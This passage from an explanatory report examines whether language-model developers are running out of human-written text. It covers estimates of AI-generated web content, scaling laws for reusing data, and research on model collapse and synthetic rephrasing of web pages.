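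People may also stop writing certain kinds of text. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that activity on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions in public, fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release. The comparison was with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had little access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where it was less useful. The number of tokens lost is tiny, but a programmer who solves a new problem with a chatbot leaves no public answer for later models to train on. The company that runs the chatbot may have a record of the conversation, which would give it an advantage over developers who rely on public text.

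### How much of the web do machines write?

A growing share of what developers collect isn't human text. For the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran an AI detector called Open Pangram on 490,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl. It flagged 10% of the pages in the July 2026 sample as written or substantially edited by AI. Among pages published after ChatGPT's release, it flagged 35%. The second figure is less reliable because, according to Pew's methodology, only 10 to 15% of pages carry a publication date in their code, and those pages aren't a random sample of the web.

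In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate a much higher overall share, with 24% of pages containing AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. They ran the same detector on 5.1 million pages in all languages, added a second detector for English pages, and corrected for both detectors' errors.

Language can't explain the gap between 10% and 24%, because Visokay's team found more AI text in English than in other languages. Part of the gap must come from AI text that detectors miss, which Pew didn't correct for. But if 24% of English pages really contain AI text, and Open Pangram wrongly flags about 1% of human pages, as its results for 2021 suggest, it would have to miss about six in ten of the AI pages to flag only 10% overall. That seems like a lot, so the two studies probably also differ in which pages they count. Visokay's team left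 out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text.

The 24% estimate may also be too high. Even after correction, the same method detects AI text on 0.8% to 4.9% of pages in 2019, depending on how well connected the site is, although hardly anyone was publishing such text then. The true share is probably between the two estimates.

AI text makes up a far larger share of new pages than of the web as a whole. Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports* cites an estimate by Graphite, a search marketing firm, that 49.9% of new English-language articles in early 2026 were mainly AI-generated. According to Visokay and colleagues, Graphite's figure has barely changed since early 2025. Meanwhile, the AI share of all pages has been rising by about 8 percentage points a year. Both can be true because, as old pages disappear, the share across all pages can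 keep rising towards a constant share among new ones.

This has a limited effect on the quantity of human text. Discarding 24% of the stock would bring the crossing forward by less than four months, and archives still hold the pages from before 2022. AI-written pages may also be adding to human ones rather than replacing them, in which case people are writing as much as before. Telling human pages from AI-written ones is a harder problem. A later section covers what happens to models trained on machine-written text.

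A developer could avoid much of the AI text by favoring well-connected sites. Visokay's team divided sites into six tiers according to how many important sites link to them. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the top tier, which includes the Internet Archive and Harvard, and on 27.5% in the bottom one. The two lowest tiers accounted for 79% of the overall increase in AI text since 2021. They also include the sites of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a French roofing contractor, along with many personal sites. Most of the text in these tiers is still human, so a filter that skipped them would lose some of the most varied human writing on the web.

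### Private text, images and video

Developers also have reserves outside the public web. The appendices to Villalobos and colleagues give rough estimates for several of them.

| Type of data | Estimate, in trillions of tokens |
|---|---|
| Indexed web, before any filtering | 510 |
| Indexed web, usable part | 50 to 200 |
| Closed platforms such as Facebook | 760 |
| Instant messages | more than 1,000 |
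| Unique emails | 625 a year |
| Images | a few hundred |
| Video | about 1,000 |

The platform figure comes from counting users, posts and average post lengths on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and Reddit, then scaling each total up by the site's share of web traffic. The team expects the results to be right only to within a factor of ten, and some of the arithmetic looks wrong. The paper lists about 60,000 Reddit posts of 48 tokens and 500,000 comments of 21 tokens a day. That comes to about 5 billion tokens a year, but the paper's figure is 75 billion. If the lower number is right, the estimate for all closed platforms falls by about half. The estimate for instant messages is too low, because it converts an average message of 5.66 words into 4.5 tokens. At the paper's own rate of 0.8 words per token, it should be about 7.

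These errors hardly affect the forecast. Adding closed platforms and instant messages to a high estimate of the indexed web gives about 3,000 trillion tokens, which would delay the crossing by about a year and a half. Developers are unlikely to get most of that, because training on private messages would seriously violate privacy and probably break the law, and because competing companies hold different parts of the stock. But Meta says it has already trained Llama 4 partly on public posts from Facebook and Instagram.

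To compare images with text, the team treats one image, or one second of video, as worth about 30 tokens. This is a compromise, since one study found that an image carries at least as much information as three tokens, while models typically use hundreds of tokens to represent one. On that basis, all the images and video together are roughly the same size as the text on the web, so they would postpone the crossing by a year or two at most. But the supply of video is much easier to expand than the supply of text. Manufacturers made about 7 billion camera sensors in 2020, and a year of continuous recording on all of them would produce about a thousand times as much video as the web now holds, though most of it would show uneventful scenes such as parked cars and empty hallways.

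Paying people to write more would be far slower. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day, every day, would produce about 70 trillion words in a year. The team estimates the writers' wages at hundreds of billions of dollars. Hiring experts to write a small amount of material that exists nowhere else may be worthwhile, but nobody is likely to fill a general training dataset with paid writing.

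### The shortage of Chinese text

The amount of text varies widely by language. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese makes up 1.3% of web content, compared with nearly half for English, 6% for Spanish and 5% for Japanese. The figures come from W3Techs, a company that tracks how websites are built. If Chinese also made up 1.3% of the 510 trillion tokens on the indexed web, that would be less than 7 trillion tokens, of which perhaps 1 to 3 trillion would be good enough to train on.

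That probably understates how much Chinese text exists, because W3Techs counts websites, not words, and a great deal of Chinese writing is inside a few very large apps. Tencent, which owns WeChat, and ByteDance, which owns Douyin, don't share their data with outside developers, so most laboratories can't use it. Both companies develop AI models themselves and are in a much better position to use it.

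The shortage hasn't kept Chinese developers from assembling large training datasets. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects, and could draw on the same English web pages as everyone else. But Chinese developers lack text about topics people discuss mainly in Chinese, such as local law, medicine and business practice. This is a shortage of coverage more than of quantity, and more English text would do little to relieve it.

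The Chinese government's response also focuses on coverage. In June 2026 the National Data Administration announced a plan to build validated training datasets by 2028 for fields including manufacturing, energy, healthcare, finance, agriculture and self-driving cars. Much of the useful material in these fields is likely to be machine logs, patient records and sensor readings, which a count of web pages would not include.

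## How far can the same text be reused?

In its forecast, Epoch assumes that reuse multiplies the effective stock of usable text by two to five. Whether that is reasonable depends on how much a model gains from each pass (one complete run through the dataset) and when further passes start to make the model worse.

Repetition helps at first because each sentence changes the model's parameters only slightly, so a single pass leaves a lot unlearned. Early in training, a sentence about the boiling point of ethanol may improve little beyond the model's spelling and grammar, but the model may pick up the fact on a later pass. After many passes, the model can learn little more from the text that applies to other text, but it can still reduce its training error by memorizing typos, phone numbers and the exact wording of particular pages. With this overfitting, the loss on new text stops falling and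 then rises. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, prove that in a simplified model of text, ordinary training can minimize its error by relying almost entirely on details peculiar to each passage.

### The value of another pass

The usual rule of thumb, that four passes are nearly as good as fresh text, comes from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, which first appeared in 2023. They trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, on parts of the C4 web dataset, and made up to 1,500 passes. They then fitted a formula for effective data, the amount of fresh text that would give the same loss:

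D′ = U·(1 + R*(1 − e^(−R/R*)))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and D′ replaces D in the Chinchilla law. R* is a fitted constant that sets how quickly repeated text loses its value. It is about 15, so each repeat is worth about 6% less than the one before.

For four passes, R is 3, and 1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−3/15)) gives 3.72, so four passes are worth 93% as much as four times the amount of new text. For 16 passes, R is 15, and the result is 1 + 15 × 0.632, or 10.5.

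| Passes | Effective data, in multiples of U | Value of the last pass, compared with fresh text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 4 | 3.7 | 85% |
| 16 | 10.5 | 38% |
| 40 | 14.9 | 8% |
| No limit | 16 | 0% |

The effect on loss is smaller than these percentages suggest. By the original Chinchilla constants, limited data added 0.163 to Chinchilla's loss. Training it on a quarter as much text for four passes would add another 0.003. Using a sixteenth as much text for 16 passes would add about 0.02, roughly a third of the gap in loss between Chinchilla and Gopher. The small increase at four passes fits the team's finding that up to four passes made no noticeable difference to loss or to scores on other tests.

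Models trained on very small datasets benefit from far more repetition. A compute-optimal model trained for one pass over 100 million unique tokens had a loss of 8.10. The lowest loss, 3.72, came from a model with about 20 times as many parameters, trained for about 60 passes. After filtering, one web collection has about 100 million tokens of text in Basque or Slovenian.

### When another pass does harm

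Effective data in this formula can level off but never fall, so the formula cannot represent rising loss. But loss did rise in some of Muennighoff and colleagues' own runs. With 100 million tokens, every model they plotted got worse at around 200 passes before improving again. They left most such runs out of the fit, expecting better training settings to prevent the rise.

Lovelace and colleagues instead built the harm into the law. They trained hundreds of models, with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens for up to 16 passes. Their simplest formula counts every repeated token as if it were fresh, then adds a penalty:

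L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P·R·N/U

P is a fitted constant. The ratio N/U is the number of parameters per unique token, and the penalty grows with it because a bigger model can memorize more and a smaller text is easier to memorize. Each extra pass reduces the data term by less than the one before, while the penalty per pass stays the same, so some number of passes is best. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives:

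(1 + R)^(1+β) = βB·U^(1−β)/(P·N)

With β at about 0.3, doubling the size of the model cuts the best number of passes by about 40%. The team's fuller version, with four fitted constants, describes the data better still. In that version, each pass does more damage than the last, and beyond a certain budget a developer should use extra computation to train a larger model with fewer passes.

To test this advice, the team trained the model that each law predicted would be best with 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 operations. They compared the models' perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 18 means the model's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among 18 equally likely tokens.

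| Law followed | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, counting repeats as fresh text | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

With half the computation, the Chinchilla recommendation was a model with 390 million parameters that made eight passes over the text, which reached 18.95. Doubling the computation made the result worse. The new model was larger and made more passes over the same text, and both changes increase overfitting.

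Muennighoff and colleagues had given the opposite advice, to favor smaller models and more passes. Lovelace and colleagues attribute this to constants that the earlier team borrowed from DeepMind's experiments. Those constants explained only 71% of the variation in loss among the earlier team's own one-pass runs. Refitted constants explain 99%, and with them the two analyses agree. But one direct comparison still favors the older advice. With 25 billion unique tokens and equal computation, a model with 6.3 billion parameters that made 9.7 passes reached a loss of 2.359, while one with 8.7 billion parameters that made 7.1 passes reached 2.376. The difference is small and comes from a single pair of runs, but those runs used fifty times as much text as the test in the table, so the best balance for large models is still uncertain.

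### Stronger weight decay and averaged models

Much of the harm from repeating text comes from the usual training settings. Weight decay pulls a model's weights towards zero during training. When that pull is stronger, a change that only helps the model recite one forum post tends to fade, while training keeps renewing a change that helps with many passages. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay from the usual 0.1 to 1.0 cut the overfitting constant P by about 70%.

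Strong weight decay gave a higher loss at every compute budget when models made only one pass over the text, but it helps when text is scarce and computation plentiful. With 250 million unique tokens, doubling the budget from 5 × 10^18 to 10^19 operations did not improve models with the usual weight decay, whose perplexity went from 22.91 to 23.13. With strong weight decay, perplexity fell from 21.66 to 20.34.

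Kim and colleagues estimated that even stronger weight decay and averaging models would reduce the text needed by a factor of 5.17, but this estimate depends on several rounds of curve fitting. They trained models of four sizes on 200 million tokens, averaged up to five copies of each, and extended the curves to infinitely many copies and then to infinitely large models. The extrapolated loss was 3.17, compared with 3.75 for the best model from the usual recipe. They then trained models by the usual recipe on 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens and found that the loss curve for this recipe reached 3.17 at just over a billion tokens.

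Only the last step stays within the range the team measured. The best set of models the team trained, five with 1.4 billion parameters each, gave the same benefit as 3.75 times as much text. A single model with strong weight decay gave the same benefit as about twice as much. The team expects the gains to carry over to larger datasets because the fitted curves for the different recipes fall at similar rates, but its largest dataset was several thousand times smaller than Olmo 3's final mix.

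Running five or eight models to answer every question would take a lot of compute, so the team had eight 300-million-parameter models generate text, then trained a single model of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original. The single model kept 83% of the improvement from combining the eight.

The team's most striking number, a 17.5-fold saving in data, comes from their test on mathematical text. The models started from Llama 3.2, a Meta model with 3 billion parameters that was already fully pre-trained. After 4 billion tokens of mathematics, eight averaged models scored 40.6% across three mathematics tests, while a model trained in the usual way on all 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%. Repetition accounts for little of the improvement. With 4 billion tokens and the original settings, the score was 30.6%. Updating the parameters after smaller batches of text raised it to 34.5%,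 repeating the text added 1.3 points, and averaging eight models added another 4.8. The model trained on 73 billion tokens had none of these changes, so the comparison partly reflects how poorly the original settings suited the task.

### Large models and mixed datasets

The four-pass rule may not hold for the largest models. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) keeps the form of the effective-data formula but lets R* vary with model size and the amount of text. When fitted to models with 14 to 600 million parameters, trained for up to 64 passes, the formula has R* shrinking as the model or the amount of text grows. Extrapolated, it supports the four-pass rule only for models of around 3 billion parameters trained on about 20 unique tokens per parameter, and implies that larger models should make fewer passes.

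At that same ratio, the fitted constants give an R* of about 4 for a model with 600 million parameters and about 0.6 for one the size of Chinchilla. Repetition could then make Chinchilla's text worth at most 1.6 times its actual amount. Epoch's central estimate implies a multiplier of about three. With a multiplier of 1.6 instead, text would run out about nine months earlier. The Chinchilla figures are extrapolated to a model more than a hundred times larger than any in the fit, and the constants have wide margins of error.

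The penalty formula also implies that the best number of passes falls by about 40% if the model and its text both become ten times larger. The two laws conflict when a developer adds text without enlarging the model. Under the penalty formula, repetition becomes safer because a larger body of text is harder to memorize, but Qin and colleagues find that repetition becomes less valuable. Their tuning of weight decay probably removed much of the harm that the penalty represents, so the two laws may describe different effects.

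These experiments repeat the whole dataset, but often only part of it is scarce. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 2,000 training runs that mixed a small amount of German, Swahili, mathematical or other specialized text with plentiful general text that never repeated. The best number of passes over the scarce text was as high as 15 to 20, and one mixture used 35 passes over Wikipedia. The general text keeps the model from fitting the details of the repeated text too closely.

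The scarce text can be a very small share of the mix. With 50 million tokens of German, the best share of German was 9.5% for a model with 101 million parameters and 1.9% for one with 539 million, which trained for longer. This helps developers who lack Chinese legal or medical text but have plenty of English, but not those who are running out of text altogether, because the method depends on a steady supply of fresh general text.

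Sedova and colleagues also compared repeating the best pages with accepting slightly worse ones. They scored web pages for quality, and the top 1% contained only 26 million tokens. After 30 billion tokens of training, the best loss was 2.80 with the top 1% of pages and 2.33 with the top 10%. In runs of up to about 5 billion tokens, the top 5% did best. A strict filter therefore makes more sense for a short training run than for a long one, which would repeat the same pages too many times.

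### Other ways of training

Standard language models predict text from left to right, while diffusion language models learn to fill in randomly hidden tokens in any order. Each pass over the text hides different tokens, so repeated sentences are harder to memorize. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model with 1.7 billion parameters on 10 billion unique tokens of Python code for around 150 passes, or about 1.5 trillion tokens in all. It overtook a left-to-right model trained under matched conditions. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) also found that diffusion models outperform left-to-right models when text is limited and computation is plentiful.

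The advantage may have more to do with the training settings than with diffusion. Xu and colleagues point out that such comparisons used the usual weak weight decay for both kinds of model. In their test, with 100 million tokens and 257 million parameters, this gave a loss of 3.60 for the diffusion model and 3.88 for the left-to-right model. With strong weight decay, the losses fell to 3.48 and 3.42, which are about equal because a diffusion model's reported loss is only an upper limit on its true loss. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion. It attributes the advantage to the random hiding of tokens and finds that left-to-right models can do as well with suitable settings. Ni and colleagues disagree, having found that adding noise to a left-to-right model's inputs or parameters helped but did not close the gap.

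Developers can borrow the useful part of diffusion without changing the kind of model they build. In addition to using strong weight decay, Xu and colleagues trained left-to-right models on both the original text and a copy with random tokens hidden. The gain was modest, equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique text. But *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) notes that replacing left-to-right models altogether would mean giving up the software developers have built around them.

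Repetition can also work well after pre-training. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares several passes over a small set of long worked solutions with one pass over a larger set, using the same amount of computation. Several passes could give better results even when more examples were available. This may be because fine-tuning mostly teaches a way of working, which a few hundred examples can show about as well as many thousands.

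### How much time reuse buys

Suppose the fivefold gain that Kim and colleagues estimate did carry over to the largest models. If demand for text grows 2.4 times a year, the number of years gained is:

log(5)/log(2.4) ≈ 1.8

That is about 22 months. The gain adds to Epoch's allowance for reuse, because the comparison recipe was already tuned for the number of passes. It would therefore delay the point when training datasets match the supply from 2028 to around 2030. The measured 3.75-fold gain would delay it by 18 months, and the 1.3-fold gain from hiding tokens would delay it by less than four months.

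The set of five models used thousands of times as much computation as a compute-optimal model making one pass over the same 200 million tokens. Kim and colleagues put the growth of pre-training computation at fourfold a year, and at that rate it would take about six years to grow that much. A laboratory that already uses most of its computation on one training run could add stronger weight decay and a few extra passes, but it would not have enough computation for the full method.

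No method of reuse can supply information that the text lacks. This follows from the data processing inequality, a theorem in information theory that processing data cannot increase the information it carries about anything else. Kim and colleagues trained a model on the original text plus text generated by another model of the same size and design, and it reached a lower loss than the model that generated the text. This result is consistent with the theorem, because the second model's training recovered information that was already in the 200 million tokens and that the first model had missed. Once a model has learned everything in an archive, it can't learn from another pass what happened after the archive was collected, or how a surgeon performs an operation that nobody has written down.

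## Can text written by models replace text written by people?

A developer who is short of human text can have a language model write more. Whether this works has been in dispute since 2023, when researchers warned that models trained on other models' output gradually come to reflect the original text less and less, an effect called model collapse. Developers have used synthetic text despite the warning, and it made up more than half of Olmo 3's mid-training tokens. However, they mostly use it in different ways from those the researchers warned about.

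### How rare content disappears

Suppose one sentence in 1,000 in some body of text is about beekeeping. A model learns from this text and writes 1,000 sentences of its own, and the next model learns only from those. Even if the first model reproduces every frequency perfectly, the chance that none of its sentences is about beekeeping is:

(1 − 1/1,000)^1,000 ≈ 37%

If that happens, the second model's training text contains nothing about beekeeping, so it can't write about it for the third. The topic can disappear in any generation and can't return, so the chance that it has gone rises to 53% after two generations, 73% after five and 84% after ten. Where beekeeping does last ten generations, it fills about six sentences in 1,000 on average, so the text exaggerates a few rare topics while losing most of the others. *RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates the same effect with a fair die. If someone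 rolls it ten times without getting a 2 and makes a new die to match the results, the new die can never land on 2.

If the model writes 10,000 sentences, the chance of losing beekeeping in the first generation falls to about 1 in 22,000. But a topic that fills one sentence in 10,000 then has the same 37% chance of being lost, and any large collection of text contains many things that people mention only once or twice.

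Language models copy frequencies less literally than this and can give some probability to a sentence they have never seen, which reduces the loss. But they also add mistakes, because a network may be too small to fit its training text, or the training procedure may not find the best fit. The next model then learns those mistakes as if they were part of the language.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) tested this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* using OPT-125m, a Meta model with 125 million parameters. Further training on a small collection of Wikipedia articles lowered its perplexity from 115 to 34. The team then split the collection into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block with 64 new tokens, producing an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next generation of the model on that dataset and repeated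 the process through generation nine.

The text got visibly worse. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with slightly muddled architectural history, while the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Later generations mostly produced text to which the original model assigned a high probability, along with some that it would never have produced.

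Perplexity rose too, but the paper is unclear about how much. It describes a loss "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which is hard to reconcile with a starting value of 34. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) looked at the same experiment in the 2023 preprint and put the final perplexity at 12.5 to 50% above the first model's. That is a serious decline in performance, but the later models had still learned a good part of the task.

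In a second version of the experiment, each generation also trained on a random tenth of the original articles, and performance fell only slightly. These models also made ten passes over their data instead of five, so the human text may not fully explain the smaller drop. The team's use of beam search to generate text probably also made the main result worse. Beam search looks for the most probable continuation, so it would have removed unusual wording even if none had been lost by chance in sampling.

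### Adding synthetic text to human text

In Shumailov and colleagues' main experiment, each generation's output replaced the human text. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues compared this with keeping the original text and adding each generation's output to it. They used models with 9 to 125 million parameters and trained every generation from scratch. Loss rose with each generation when new text replaced old, but stayed the same or fell when the text accumulated.

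Accumulation also makes the dataset larger, so the team tested a dataset that grew at the same rate but contained only synthetic text. Models trained on it still got worse, though more slowly, so keeping the original text helped in a way that dataset size alone did not explain.

The team also proved a version of the result for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If c is the first model's error, the error of the nth model is:

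Replacing: c × n

Accumulating: c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

After ten generations the error is 10c in the first case and about 1.55c in the second. In the second case it never exceeds π²/6 times c, or about 1.64c, however many generations follow. The tenth generation's noise affects only a tenth of the accumulated data, and because the error is squared, that noise adds only a hundredth as much error as the first generation's.

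The language experiment is limited evidence about human text because its "real" data was TinyStories, a collection of kindergarten-level stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so there was little rare human material to lose. The team's test with 200,000 photographs of faces is more informative about that kind of loss. With accumulation, error still rose slowly, and the generated faces still varied by gender but no longer seemed to include details such as glasses.

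Schaeffer and colleagues, some of whom also worked on that study, argue that accumulation is much closer to practice, because training a model doesn't remove existing text from the internet. That seems right, and developers also keep old copies of the web. But they train on only a sample of what accumulates, and if the synthetic share of the total keeps growing, the human share of the sample shrinks. Loss appears to stabilize in experiments that sample this way, but nobody has proved that it must. Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, conclude that there should be considerably less generated text than original text. The web as a whole still meets that condition, though its newest pages may not.

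*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob et al., 2024) argues that even 1% synthetic data can be enough to cause collapse, meaning that adding more data stops improving the model. It also argues that larger models may reduce the problem but don't entirely prevent it. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani et al., 2025) objects that the theory concerns simplified models such as regression, and that the 1% result came from a 124-million-parameter model trained on children's stories.

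A short calculation also suggests that 1% synthetic data should have little effect on a capable model. A model that exactly fits a mixture of 99% human and 1% synthetic documents assigns every human document at least 99% of the probability that a perfect model of human text would. This adds at most about 0.01 to the total loss over the whole document. The damage can be greater in a model too simple to tell the two kinds of text apart, which may be why the regression results look so much worse.

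Much of the disagreement is about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. The term can mean a catastrophic rise in loss, any rise at all, or a rise that never stops. It can also mean that output becomes less varied, that distinct kinds of content merge, that rare content disappears, or that models begin to produce things with no basis in the real data. The eighth definition is a change in how quickly extra data improves the model. In one image experiment, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then leveled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited it as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse.

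Schaeffer and colleagues expect no catastrophic or endless rise in loss as long as human text stays in the mix, but they expect models to lose some rare content. They also calculate that if models simply copied frequencies, as in the beekeeping example, total collapse would take trillions of generations with a quadrillion tokens. But total collapse means only one item is left, and beekeeping would disappear long before that. Average loss would give little warning of that disappearance.

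### Rephrasing human text

Shumailov and colleagues trained models on text that had passed through many earlier models, but most synthetic pre-training text now comes from models rewriting pages written by people. For example, a model might turn a rambling forum post into a clear article or a list of questions and answers. Each output has its own human source, so the range of topics comes from people rather than from the subjects a model writes about most often.

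Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens. With large amounts of data, a mix of one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached a given loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. The best share of rephrased text was around 30%, and rephrased text by itself was no faster than web text. The team also had a model write textbook chapters from keywords, without a source page. Training on these chapters alone gave a clearly higher loss. A mix with one-third textbook chapters overtook web text after about 20 billion tokens, but a mix with two-thirds did worse than web text.

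Most serious developers would probably see a speed-up smaller than 5 to 10 times, because the comparison text was unfiltered Common Crawl. Rewriting cleans up messy pages, so developers who have already filtered those out have less to gain. The study also covers only one generation of synthetic text, so it can't show what happens when models rephrase pages that earlier models had rephrased.

*BeyondWeb* (2025), a paper from the data company DatologyAI, reports gains of similar size. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on a mix with 40% BeyondWeb text needed 23.2 billion tokens to match the result of training on 180 billion tokens from RedPajama, a lightly filtered web collection, which is a 7.7-fold speed-up. Against Nemotron-Synth, a strong rival synthetic dataset, the speed-up was 2.7-fold. DatologyAI sells this kind of data preparation. Its rephrasing also started from better pages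 than RedPajama contains, so the 2.7-fold figure is the fairer guide to what its particular method adds.

The company's smaller experiments separate some of these effects. Each used a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of training.

| Training text | Average score on 14 tests |
|---|---|
| 10 billion tokens of good web text, used twice | 45.5% |
| 20 billion tokens of web text, used once | 46.2% |
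| Half web text, half continuations written by a model | 46.2% |
| Half good web text, half summaries of it | 46.7% |
| Half good web text, half rephrased poor web text | 48.6% |
| Half good web text, half rephrased versions of it | 49.2% |
| Half good web text, half BeyondWeb text | 50.4% |

Rephrasing the good text gained 3.7 points more than repeating it. It even beat adding fresh web text, although part of that advantage must have come from outside the dataset. Llama 3.1, for example, wrote the continuations and was trained on far more than 20 billion tokens, and the paper acknowledges that it may have added knowledge. Synthetic text therefore seems to get around the shortage of human text partly by distilling a model that was already trained on a lot of it.

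### Who supplies the extra knowledge?

Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, come closer to separating the two. They added a term to the Chinchilla law for the share of rewritten text and counted the computation used for rewriting. For each token, a model does about two operations per parameter to read the source and another two to write the new version, compared with six for training. If the rewriter is as large as the new model, rewriting a token therefore takes two-thirds as much computation as training on it. If the rewriter is small and the new model is large, rewriting adds very little computation, which helps to explain why the best share of rewritten text rose with the computing budget, from under 10% at 3 × 10^18 operations to 32% at 10^22.

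At the larger budget, the team's best model predicted text better than its rewriter in 10 of 16 collections, though it used only about a tenth as much computation in training. A rewriter's ability therefore doesn't set an upper limit on what a model can learn from its output.

But the gains over human text alone varied widely. The team measured loss in bits per byte, where lower is better. Adding rewrites improved the score on Wikipedia articles only from 0.726 to 0.716, and on one large web collection the score got slightly worse, from 0.827 to 0.828. On computer code it improved from 1.106 to 0.694, which accounts for about a third of the average gain across the 16 collections. The human text in this experiment was educational web pages with little code, while the rewriter had trained on a lot of it, so the biggest gain came from human work that had reached the new model mainly through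 the rewriter.

The team's other experiment removes that advantage. The team used only 5 billion tokens of human text, and the rewriter was trained on those tokens and was the same size as the new model. The new model still beat the best model trained on the human text alone, at every size up to 3 billion parameters. As in Kim and colleagues' experiment with generated text, the gain came without any new facts from outside.

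Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, tried to get as much as possible out of a scarce human dataset. They gave models a tenth of the compute-optimal amount of text and used a second model to rephrase it. When progress stalled, they retrained the rephrasing model to concentrate on material the first model hadn't learned. This method matched the benefit of 3.4 to 5.2 times as much fresh text as repeating the dataset did. If that carried over to the largest models, and demand for text kept growing 2.4 times a year, it would delay the point when training datasets grow as large as the supply of human text by 17 to 23 months.

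That condition is very uncertain. The largest of these models had 2 billion parameters, and the rephrasing models started from a model already trained on other text. Yu and Xiong also used a collection of instructions and answers to choose useful material, which may have favored text that helps on the question-answering tests they used for scoring.

Studies disagree about how the best share of synthetic text changes with scale. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) found that it rose from about 12.5% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 25% for one with 6 billion. Kang and colleagues found that the best share of question-and-answer text fell from about half to 30% as models and datasets grew. The studies used different source text and kinds of synthetic text, and only Roberts and colleagues counted the resources used to generate the synthetic text. Still, results at the largest settings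 in all three studies suggest a best share between a quarter and a third for general web text. In Roberts and colleagues' tests on mathematics and code, the best share reached 100%, but the model that did the rewriting had been trained on far better text in those subjects than the educational pages.

Developers already use rephrasing on a very large scale. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text, over half the size of Llama 3's training dataset. About 6.5 trillion of those tokens came from rephrasing web pages. *BeyondWeb* lists Kimi K2, Grok and GPT-5 among the models whose developers report using or benefiting from rephrased text.

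But more synthetic text doesn't always help. DatologyAI found that with a trillion tokens of training, gains faded unless the text was rewritten in varied styles. Using a larger model to do the rewriting doesn't reliably help either. In Kang and colleagues' tests, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters produced better training text than one with 3 billion, but a version with 70 billion did no better, and its encyclopedia-style rewrites were worse.

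### Grounding and verification

In *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, Leandro von Werra gives two reasons synthetic text can be useful even though models' own output isn't very diverse. One is grounding, which means giving the model a human-written source to work from. When he asked Claude for a story about a historical event, three of its four attempts were about the Lighthouse of Alexandria. Asking for a more obscure event would bring variety, but the model might invent the facts. Putting a Wikipedia article in the prompt supplies both the subject and the facts.

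Grounding requires sources written by people and a check that the new version is faithful to them. Yu and Xiong rejected rephrased text more than 1.25 times as long as its source, since extra length often means added material, and used other models to judge whether the meaning had survived. One judge was trained on 10,000 labels produced by Google's Gemini and agreed with such labels 95% of the time. Models can therefore do much of the checking once people have written the sources. But an error rate of a few percent matters for rare facts, because there may be no other page to correct a mistake.

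Von Werra's other safeguard is verification. If a model proposes fixes for a bug, a developer can run the program's tests and keep only the ones that pass. The model can also write extra tests, which is usually easier than fixing the bug. This method goes further than rephrasing because it can produce correct material that no person wrote. People still supply the program, many of the tests and often the bug report. Learning by practice relies on the same kind of check.

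A verifier can filter out errors in a model's text, but it doesn't make the text more varied. If a model wrote a thousand correct proofs that all used the same trick, a proof checker would accept every one. Verification is also much harder in subjects where a computer can't do it alone. Von Werra contrasts mathematics, which consists largely of text that a program can check, with experimental science, where testing a claim often means running an experiment.

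### How much human text is still needed?

Rephrasing reduces the amount of human writing needed for ordinary pre-training text but doesn't eliminate the need for it. Taken at face value, Kang and colleagues' speed-up would let a developer reach a given loss with a fifth to a tenth as much human text, even counting the pages that the model rephrased. Yu and Xiong's results, which also come from small models, suggest that rephrasing needs a third to a fifth as much human text as repetition does. A developer could combine rephrasing with the better training settings described earlier, but the savings probably overlap, because both help a model learn what it missed in the same pages.

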